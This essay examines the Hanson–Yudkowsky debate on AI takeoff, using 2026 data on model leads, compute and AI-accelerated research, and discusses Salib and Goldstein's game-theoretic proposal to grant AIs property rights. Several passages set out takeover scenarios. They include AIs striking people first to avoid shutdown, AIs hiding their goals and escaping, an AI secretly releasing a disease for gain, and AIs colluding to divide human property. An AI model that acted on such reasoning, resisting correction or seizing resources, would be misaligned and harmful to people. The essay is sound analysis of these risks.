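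Hanson read the essay and still disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky said it only looks like luck because people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't show how often other paths would lead to values that humans could also admire, and neither man had a way to measure this.

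Hanson had answered the original question by saying that he was describing the universe "as it is", not as he wanted it to be. This fairly answers the charge that he approved of everything he predicted. But Yudkowsky had also asked what would be good about the future, and an accurate forecast of a worthless future would be a strong reason to try to change it. Hanson's example of emulations who hardly mind dying shows only that he could tolerate a change in one value.

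By 2023, Hanson was recommending as well as describing. His Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) argues that people must free their artificial descendants to adapt and to choose what they become. To recommend this, he has to expect their choices to produce something worthwhile. He came closer to saying why in 2025, when he doubted that joy is rare among possible minds. If he is right, a future of changed values could still be full of lives that people would recognise as good.

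In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated how fast human values change, a point he also raised against the 2025 book. He thought cultures had changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expected that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. Today's people might then live alongside more powerful human descendants who do not share their values. He granted that a single AI's foom was less likely than a whole world's growth to preserve the property of people who had fallen behind. He also thought retirement on old investments "far from assured" if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. The comparison extends the danger to human descendants without reducing it, and it weakens his own case for law.

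Law can partly address the value argument. If people keep their land and savings, they can go on living by their own values, and the future contains at least that much good. Someone who mainly wants people to survive and live well might accept the tiny share that Hanson expected them to keep. But Yudkowsky was judging the future as a whole, and nearly all of it would still serve other goals, even if nobody ever broke a contract.

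### Setting the goals before the AI exists

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for settling the goals of the first very capable AI before it exists. In "What I Think, If Not Why" (11 December), he described a default outcome in which researchers with shallow insight build an AI that can improve itself. Its early changes make it more capable but let its values drift. Once it can improve itself reliably, whatever values it has by then become permanent. He said the argument would hold just as well if the AI's rise took two years rather than a week. On this account, waiting to see what goals the AI has is dangerous because by the time people find out, they may have no way to change them.

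Yudkowsky proposed finding out what the whole human species would want after reflection and adopting whatever had the most coherent support, so that programmers would not write their own politics into the machine. He hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, recede into the background and eventually shut itself down, but he said he must not program that hope in directly. Hanson answered that one group would still be choosing the procedure for everyone, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared his proposal to dividing a pie into equal shares, which he said does not deserve the same blame as taking the whole pie. This is a defense of his intentions, but people who had no say in the division might still resist it.

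Hanson accepted part of this programme despite the quarrel. In "Stuck In Throat" (30 November), he said he did not disagree with its conclusion that, if nobody can stop all other attempts at AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with one whose goals its makers really know. He could not accept the premises, especially the claim that an AI might double in ability within an hour. In mid-December, when Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson approved of people working on such plans while the chance of needing them was small. But he feared that the scenario would draw too much attention away from other problems, and he asked whether the thinking could wait until the problem appeared.

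In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were less certain that one AI would win. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes whether there will be one dominant AI or several as "a hard call". Several AIs might also merge, or jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. The sequence also counts any number of copies working towards the same end as one AI, so a large population of machines may still not provide the rivalry that Hanson's argument needs. Even if there are real rivals, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to respect one another's property but not people's. They compare human ownership to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could predict the day the humans there would take over, but the arrangement would not last.

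Bayesian Investor thinks Yudkowsky and Soares try in the book to move beyond the sudden takeoff of their earlier work, but still reason as if they assumed it. Their advice has changed more. The 2008 plan had a careful team building a friendly AI first. The book, as Ethics Unwrapped summarises it, starts from the premise that nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI act in people's interests, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no one should build a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They propose monitoring computer chips, which Asterisk's *More Was Possible* calls draconian. That review also points out that even mildly different accounts of an AI takeover suggest substantially different research and policy. Another path they mention is to hold back AI while people work on augmenting human intelligence, so that smarter humans can solve the problem. Governments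 would have to enforce any such delay, so even the case for putting the AI's goals first now depends on human law to provide the time it needs.

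## Whether power will be spread among many AI systems

The institutional view depends first on shared growth, because courts and contracts can do little to constrain an AI with no equals. Hanson made his main argument for shared growth in "Shared AI Wins", posted on 6 December 2008 in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that AIs of different designs could not pass on what they had learned. Companies have since built systems that provide evidence about both positions.

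### What each man expected in 2008

Hanson argued that builders who kept to odd standards usually ended up on the margins, and he expected the same in AI. Groups that share standards can add to one another's work, and a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats them. His examples of designs that lost out to a common standard included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He also thought an AI would need a great deal of ready-made content, not just a good design. His example was Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand, though he was not sure that Cyc itself would get a sharing community started.

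Yudkowsky argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it in what amounts to a different language. He noted that programmers in 2008 rarely bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI. Instead, they gave it some standard examples and let it learn everything again.

In his post, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and a suitable mathematical design. In the comments, which he and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky asked whether a growing child is an example of raw data fed into the right design. Hanson replied that genes guide which patterns a child looks for, that parents direct its attention, and that an AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what people already know.

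### How the predictions turned out

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Knowledge also passes between models more easily than Yudkowsky expected. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had made by training Alibaba's and Meta's models on the output of its own larger one. Two networks may well store the idea of an apple differently, but one can still learn from the English that the other writes. Several companies also publish open weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and adapt a model.

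Raw data worked much better than Hanson expected. Developers write very little knowledge into a language model by hand. They train a general design on an enormous amount of text, and the model acquires abilities in many fields. People wrote that text, so Hanson could answer that it is the inheritance he was talking about, but nobody had to put it into a standard form first, as Cyc's staff did. A newcomer with enough chips can therefore start from much the same material as an established group without joining its community. This access weakens Hanson's reason for expecting loners to fail and makes it harder for any one company to keep the material to itself.

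Yudkowsky misjudged the method too. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", posted the day after "Shared AI Wins", he recalled telling an acquaintance that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He listed ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to raise enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural network on it, which is close to what the leading laboratories later did. He acknowledged that such hopes were not necessarily false.

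In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". He took this as a reminder that events can be more extreme than the claims he is prepared to defend. However, his remark is about speed rather than locality, the subject of the 2008 dispute. The gains of the 2010s came largely from bigger networks and longer training, which several companies could afford at once. In the same comments he distinguished those gains from a later point when a system can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. Shared progress before that point is evidence for Hanson's view, but we can't infer from it what would happen afterward.

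### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks.

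Those figures count models, and a company can replace its own model at the top. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI held the lead with two models from September 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 31 March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later. Some changes in the lead may also be noise. Epoch's data to June 2026 put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with a margin of error of several points on each.

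The most recent change at the frontier shows how quickly rivals can respond. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. By 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2. OpenAI must have had its model nearly ready, because it cannot have done four months' work in ten days.

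A public ranking can mislead outsiders about who has built the best model, because laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them. Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the recent speed-up at Anthropic shows clearly only when its unreleased models are included.

Open-weight models show how far everyone else is behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or about 8 points. It had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points. The increase is too small to show that the leaders are pulling further ahead.

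For computer hacking, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. By October, Epoch estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months on its own index. Models that far behind can still be highly capable. In an offline test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. So the ability to do serious harm is already spreading well beyond the leading laboratories. Hanson's argument also requires the ability to resist the leader to spread, and tests of how well models attack software provide less evidence about that.

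### Who has the computing power

Computing power is more concentrated than ability. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership differs from use because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of computing power for five leading developers in December 2025, expressed as equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips.

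| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

On these figures, the largest user had less than three times as much as the fifth-largest, and Google DeepMind may have been first. The order may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

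The companies also depend on one another. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own laboratory, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to both Google and Anthropic. Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" lists such purchases among the things that narrow a winner's lead, since suppliers share in the gain. A supplier can also cut off a customer that becomes dangerous, unless the customer has found another source.

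The distribution looks different by country. About 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Five competing laboratories may still all answer to one government. If the US government took control of them in an emergency, much of the spread of power among American companies would disappear by law, even if no AI had outgrown the rest.

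### When AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky expected feedback to produce a local takeoff, and laboratories now report something like the start of that feedback. The average Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company has published a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold. Epoch estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. These figures measure activity and opinion more than discoveries, since a researcher who writes code eight times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

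METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on the models themselves in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had the equivalent of two and a half people at the company for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

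METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these reports as very weak evidence, and one person's speed on a task is a poor guide to the speed of a whole company.

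Comparing Anthropic with the whole industry is more relevant to locality. Using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic alone and 1.4 times for all developers together. If both figures are right, Anthropic has sped up more than the industry as a whole. But METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The estimate for Anthropic also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

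Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but it also means that a leading laboratory is deliberately keeping its methods from rivals, which is how one project pulls ahead in Yudkowsky's steep landscape.

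### Whether the loop sustains itself

Research can speed up without the process being able to keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help people find further improvements. Progress so far can also make the next improvement harder or easier to find. Acceleration sustains itself if

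a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

- a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of new improvements
- b is the effect of AI ability on that pace
- c is the effect of better algorithms on AI ability

If a is 0.4, for instance, b times c must exceed 0.6 for the total of a and b times c to pass 1. When the total is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate itself rises. The threshold resembles Yudkowsky's k from 2008, but it allows for diminishing returns, which addresses one of Hanson's complaints. Ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, and a is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

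Using the data available, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to a little over threefold in a year, while 15% compounds to about sevenfold. The loop therefore falls well short of the threshold, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

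The estimate relies heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the true figure could be lower for several reasons. People may remain necessary for some parts of research. Experiments need chips, so a shortage of chips could limit research even if AI systems suggest more experiments. The systems may also improve mostly at narrow optimisation problems.

METR's finding two months later is compatible with this result. METR attributes the speed-up mostly to AI, but Anthropic's computing power was still growing fast, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if computing power stopped growing. A laboratory below the threshold has to keep buying chips and raising money to maintain its pace, so it still needs the rest of the economy. It would need the economy less after crossing the threshold. If several laboratories crossed at about the same time, the takeoff could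 be extremely fast and still be shared.

### Many agents, few sets of goals

The number of leading companies is a poor guide to the number of independent parties among the AIs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (running copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If a thousand firms each ran a million agents, and every agent used one of five models, the billion agents would have only five sets of goals from training.

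Copies of a model begin with the same weights, and so with whatever goals training gave the model. Whether they act as one party depends partly on what those goals are about. If each copy wants the world to contain more paperclips, none of them cares which copy makes them, so they have every reason to work together. But two copies hired by rival firms are opponents if each wants to complete the task it was given. Separate instructions and memories would make them even less likely to act together. Companies sell agents on the understanding that they will serve whoever hires them, but developers cannot yet be sure that training produces only that goal. In several incidents in 2026, many agents did act together.

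Hanson's argument relies on rivals refusing to deal with an AI that breaks the rules. That refusal is less reliable if the auditor, the supplier and the arbitrator are all copies of the AI under suspicion. Even without plotting, they could miss the same things. Distillation, which helps weaker companies keep up, may make this worse. A model trained on another's answers could pick up some of its habits along with its skills, so the goals of these companies' models could become less varied.

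### A singleton that forms later

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a world that begins with many independent AIs could still come under the control of a single power, which he called a singleton. He was particularly concerned with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let one party dominate the world completely. If nobody gains this advantage when machines first match people, somebody may gain it later.

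Power could become concentrated through a second technological transition, even if the first left it divided. Suppose brain emulations come first, as Hanson expected, and many firms and states have them. The emulations might then develop artificial minds far more capable than themselves, and whoever did so first could pull ahead.

Bostrom also thought organisations might grow much larger. Human firms spend a lot of effort supervising and paying employees who have their own interests. Copies of a single mind that cared more about their group than about their own survival would need far less supervision. Bostrom called such groups superorganisms. Without the usual drawbacks of size, the largest might keep absorbing or outcompeting the others.

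The remaining powers could instead unite by treaty. This would let them avoid arms races and wars, but they would have to agree on shares and make sure everyone kept to the agreement. Bostrom suggested that advanced technology might make agreements easier to monitor and enforce. A singleton formed this way could include property rights in its founding terms, provided people still had enough power at that point to insist on them.

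There are reasons to doubt each route. During a second transition, the leader's rivals would already have capable AIs to help them spy on the leader, copy its advances and defend themselves. Copies of an AI can diverge as they learn different things, so a superorganism made of them might split. Weaker parties to a treaty would have to trust that nobody could take over the body that enforced it. Bostrom's argument still shows that an even distribution of power in 2026 does not guarantee one in 2040.

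### From a small lead to a large one

A second transition could begin from a very small lead. Suppose two projects each double their ability every 4 months, and one is 2 months ahead. The leader is then 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival, and this ratio stays the same while both keep their pace. Now suppose the leader finds a way to double every month for half a year. The outcome depends on whether the rival can do the same.

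| What happens over six months | Leader multiplies by | Rival multiplies by | Leader's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 4 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| The leader doubles every month, the rival every 4 months | 64 | 2.8 | 32 times |
| Both reach monthly doubling, the rival 2 months later | 64 | 22.6 | 4 times |

Even if the leader stopped improving, the rival would need 20 months at its old pace to close a 32-fold lead. If the rival finds the same method on schedule, it stays 2 months behind and the ratio settles at 4. Rapid progress widens the gap in ability even when the gap in time stays the same, but the ratio reaches 32 rather than 4 mostly because the leader's method doesn't spread. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether such methods would spread. A more capable AI would still need chips, money and access to the physical world to turn its lead into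 power.

In a local takeoff, one company would probably lead Epoch's index through several releases by a growing margin. The open-weight lag would grow from months towards years, and an estimate like METR's would keep rising for one laboratory while the figure for all developers stayed flat. The clearest sign would be a single laboratory passing the 15% threshold and continuing to accelerate without buying more chips. Since a company can withhold its best model, the public index might show little of this until late. Evaluators who can test unreleased models would see it sooner and could report it if the company let them.

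## Whether AIs would gain more by trading with people than by taking from them

Even if power stays spread among many AIs, people need some reason to expect that those AIs will trade with them rather than rob them. One possible reason is that trade benefits the AIs too. When Yudkowsky compared 10 units from trading with 1,000 from taking over, he counted trade as a single event, but a trading partner can be useful more than once. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make the fullest case for peace based on trade. They propose giving capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, even if people dislike the AIs' goals.

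Their argument concerns AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would still lose something in a fight.

### Why each side strikes first

Suppose an AI of this kind pursues something people do not want. People will try to switch it off or retrain it, because it uses resources and produces nothing they value. The AI expects this and can be sure of preventing it only by making people unable to act. People, in turn, expect the AI to try this. Salib and Goldstein treat the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

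| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on assuming that war destroys resources and that it is better to strike than to be struck. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce an easier game. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

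Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can, and a court could do nothing worse to it.

### Why a promise not to harm AIs is too weak

People might instead give AIs a right not to be deleted or needlessly retrained, rather like the laws against cruelty to animals. They could still make the AIs work for them. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs, again with the AI's first:

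| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

With these numbers, the right keeps the peace. An exploited AI obeys because it gets 1,500 rather than 1,000, and people keep exploiting it because they get 3,500 rather than 3,000. People would be in more danger if they were kinder and left the AI alone, because it would then do better by attacking.

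This peace is fragile because the right moves value from people to the AI without creating any. When the AI obeys and people exploit it, the two sides have 5,000 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. If war were somewhat more destructive, so that the total was 3,999, no division could satisfy both sides. The AI also has little reason to believe the promise, since people lose value by keeping it. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they may prefer to attack while they can still win.

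### How small bargains could add up to peace

A court can enforce a contract to design a vaccine in return for computing time, but a contract not to start a war would be worthless because there might be no courts left after a breach. Salib and Goldstein compare the payoffs from a bargain like the vaccine contract with and without a court, listing the buyer's payoff first.

| What happens | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
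|---|---|---|
| Neither side performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Both perform | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

When a court can make a cheat pay compensation, both sides do best by keeping their bargain. Without a court, each side does best by cheating, so nobody trades. The AI also needs property rights, or anyone could take what it earned. It needs the right to sue people who damage it, or they could use threats to extort bargains from it.

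A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001, and the original game has changed:

| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI that trusts people now does better by trading. An AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it would get 1,000 that way and nothing by trading. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, trading is better as long as the AI thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. If future trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. Hanson's warning that belief in a total war can create one also applies to this game. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous,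 because giving up the chance to exploit weak AIs would show that people intend to trade.

Their model gives a bargain years away the same value as one today. They say discounting the future would generally just mean more bargains are needed, but with their numbers this holds only for very patient parties. If each round is worth a fraction d less than the round before, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/d in total. That exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. If a round lasts a day, the limit is about 20% a year. An AI that saw a one-in-four chance each year of being replaced by a newer model would do better to attack, even if it trusted people completely. Larger bargains or a more damaging war would raise this limit.

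In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Filan raised the problem that if both sides can foresee a date after which trade will stop being worthwhile, each has a reason to attack just before it, and then to attack before the other does. Salib accepted this and told Filan to be "medium worried". Salib's scheme depends on both sides thinking that trade might continue indefinitely.

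The model also has only two players, so an AI that attacks people loses all its trade. When many AIs trade with one another, an AI that attacks people loses only its trade with people, unless the other AIs have some reason to object. This matters a great deal for the institutional view, which assumes a world with many AIs trading.

Evidence from human conflicts gives the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In both cases, however, the two groups had roughly similar abilities and needed much the same things to live.

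### What a far more capable AI would still buy

The small bargains can continue only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many assume, but they think this advantage will probably run out. Their case for continued trade then rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on how much each party gives up to do a task.

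In one example, an AI's main goal is to discover prime numbers, and it needs somebody to maintain its computers. In an hour, the AI can find 1,000 primes or service 10 racks of computers, while a person can find 1 prime or service 1 rack. The AI is ten times better at servicing racks and a thousand times better at finding primes.

| | Primes per hour | Racks per hour | Cost of servicing one rack |
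|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 10 | 100 primes |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 prime |

In the time the AI takes to service one rack, it could find 100 primes. It gains by paying a person anything worth less than 100 primes to do the work, and the person gains from any payment worth more than 1 prime. If the payment is worth 20 primes, the AI gains 80 on every rack. If the AI became ten times better at finding primes and no better at servicing racks, it would gain even more by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein therefore think trade could last long after AIs surpass people, and could even make people very rich.

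The example assumes that the AI's time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so the real limit would be something like computer chips or electricity. Explaining a job to a person may also take more effort than the job is worth. Filan imagined server racks so delicate that the AI would find it easier to clean them itself than to tell a person which parts not to touch.

### Why the gains may not keep anyone alive

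Comparative advantage determines which party should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. In the example, the AI will never pay more than 100 primes for an hour's work, because above that price it would service the rack itself. Suppose the AI could find 150 primes with the land and power needed to keep a person alive for that hour. If it bids for that land and power in the same market, someone who owns nothing can't afford them even at the highest wage and starves, although every trade is voluntary and benefits both sides.

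An AI that is free to take has a stronger reason to stop trading. At a price of 20, trade saves it 80 primes an hour, while seizing the person's land and power would gain it 150. Comparative advantage explains why trading can be better than leaving each other alone, but not whether it is better than replacing the other party and using what they live on.

Yudkowsky made this objection in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky compared asking for that light with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. He also wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit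 if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. But he says the calculation assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work did not always pay for their hay. Europeans did not always gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. He also doubts that AIs would be content with little, because companies will keep building AIs that work harder at harder problems.

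In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) addresses the same comparison to defend his claim that AI will not make human labour worthless. He argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and that they will own the AIs and spend the gains on things other people make. Owning the AIs would help people even if wages collapsed, but this assumes that their ownership lasts, which Yudkowsky denies.

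### What Salib and Barnett say in reply

Salib largely concedes the point about wages. He told Filan that no economy guarantees any particular wage, and that a large surplus of workers could drive pay almost to zero. Much depends on which resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein had already written that an AI short of energy would rather let people starve than share its power supply with them. An AI short of advanced chips would be less dangerous, because people do not need those chips to live. In the example, extra power would be worth little to an AI without chips to use it, so the gain from seizing it could fall from 150 primes to well below 80.

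Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might also end an energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power. But it would still need power to run its chips, so it could run short of energy again as chips became plentiful. They show that trade with very capable AIs could last, but do not claim that it must.

Salib's second answer in the interview was that even if people will eventually have nothing to sell, a period of profitable trade would bring AIs under the law. People could then use the law to influence what happens next, perhaps by making an AI's rights depend on its accepting a slower pace of improvement. This would work only if AIs did not already foresee that this trade would end.

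Matthew Barnett, who used to work at Epoch AI, also wrote about this earlier period. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that the first AIs with goals of their own would be too weak to take over the world. If their owners could delete or modify them, these AIs would hide their real goals and try to escape, and people would have to watch them ever more closely. An AI that owned itself and could earn money could pursue its goals in the open. Barnett thought people would lose little by granting these rights if AIs turned out to share human goals, since those AIs could give their earnings away. He also wanted to keep controls on AIs, and thought the two approaches could work together.

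The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this was like stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. He argued that wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that would gain by breaking them will look for a way to do so. Barnett answered with the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. If it were about as capable as a person, theft would risk prison or deactivation, while honest work would let it buy paperclips. Byrnes then imagined an AI that could double its wealth if the people managing its contract died. Since AIs do not fall ill, it might secretly release a disease even with a 40% chance of getting caught. He added that AIs in general could gain by agreeing to wipe people out and divide the victims' property among themselves.

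Byrnes is right that property rights do not remove the motive for crimes that would still benefit an AI. But they do give it something to lose, which it lacks if it already expects to be deleted and deletion is the only possible penalty. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that courts can catch, and it does not address the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes. Barnett also does not seem to count on wages to support people, since Filan mentioned that Barnett thinks wages could well fall below what a person needs to survive.

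### Practical objections to giving AIs rights

An AI could use its earnings to prepare for war. Salib and Goldstein borrow a simple model of this danger from research on human wars. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 40%. Now suppose trade has made the AI strong enough to win nine times out of ten. It will demand at least 72%, while people would fight rather than accept less than 8%. A peaceful division is still possible, but people's share now lies between 8% and 28%, and it would shrink further as the AI grew stronger.

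Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. They would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight, to buy weapons or to invest in political influence, and would require it to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny it any right to copy itself freely or keep its abilities private. People might build a system able to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that a takeover would destroy what the AI wanted most. These measures would need regulators who could detect a breach while still strong enough to punish it.

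Companies may also refuse to build AIs they cannot own. Filan suggested that the proposal might work like a pause on AI development. Salib agreed that suddenly granting full rights could lead companies to move abroad or to build systems with no goals of their own. He suggested letting the developer take a share of the AI's revenue, perhaps 15% or 20%, until the developer had earned a large multiple of its investment. That would preserve some incentive to build, but it would act as a tax on the trade that is supposed to keep the peace. An AI with rights might also refuse training that would alter its goals.

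It is also unclear what counts as one AI. The owner of a bank account might be a set of weights, the weights together with the software that runs them, or a single conversation. Salib would choose whichever arrangement works at the lowest cost rather than look for a natural unit. The law once treated a household's property as the father's, and it now treats a corporation of thousands of people as one party. The choice is harder for AIs because they can be copied. If each copy counts separately, an AI could pass its money to a new copy and leave its debts behind. If all copies count as one, a fine for one copy's offence could fall on millions of others that had nothing to do with it.

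### The law today and what earnings could show

No country is known to let an AI own property in its own name. As Salib described it, an AI is currently the property of its maker or owner. If it controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, its owner could take the coins and the AI would have no legal complaint. An AI can manage money that belongs to a person or a company, but it cannot go to court to keep any of it. Some American states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These state laws make it less likely that people will grant AIs rights early, which Salib and Goldstein recommend, though later legislatures could repeal the laws.

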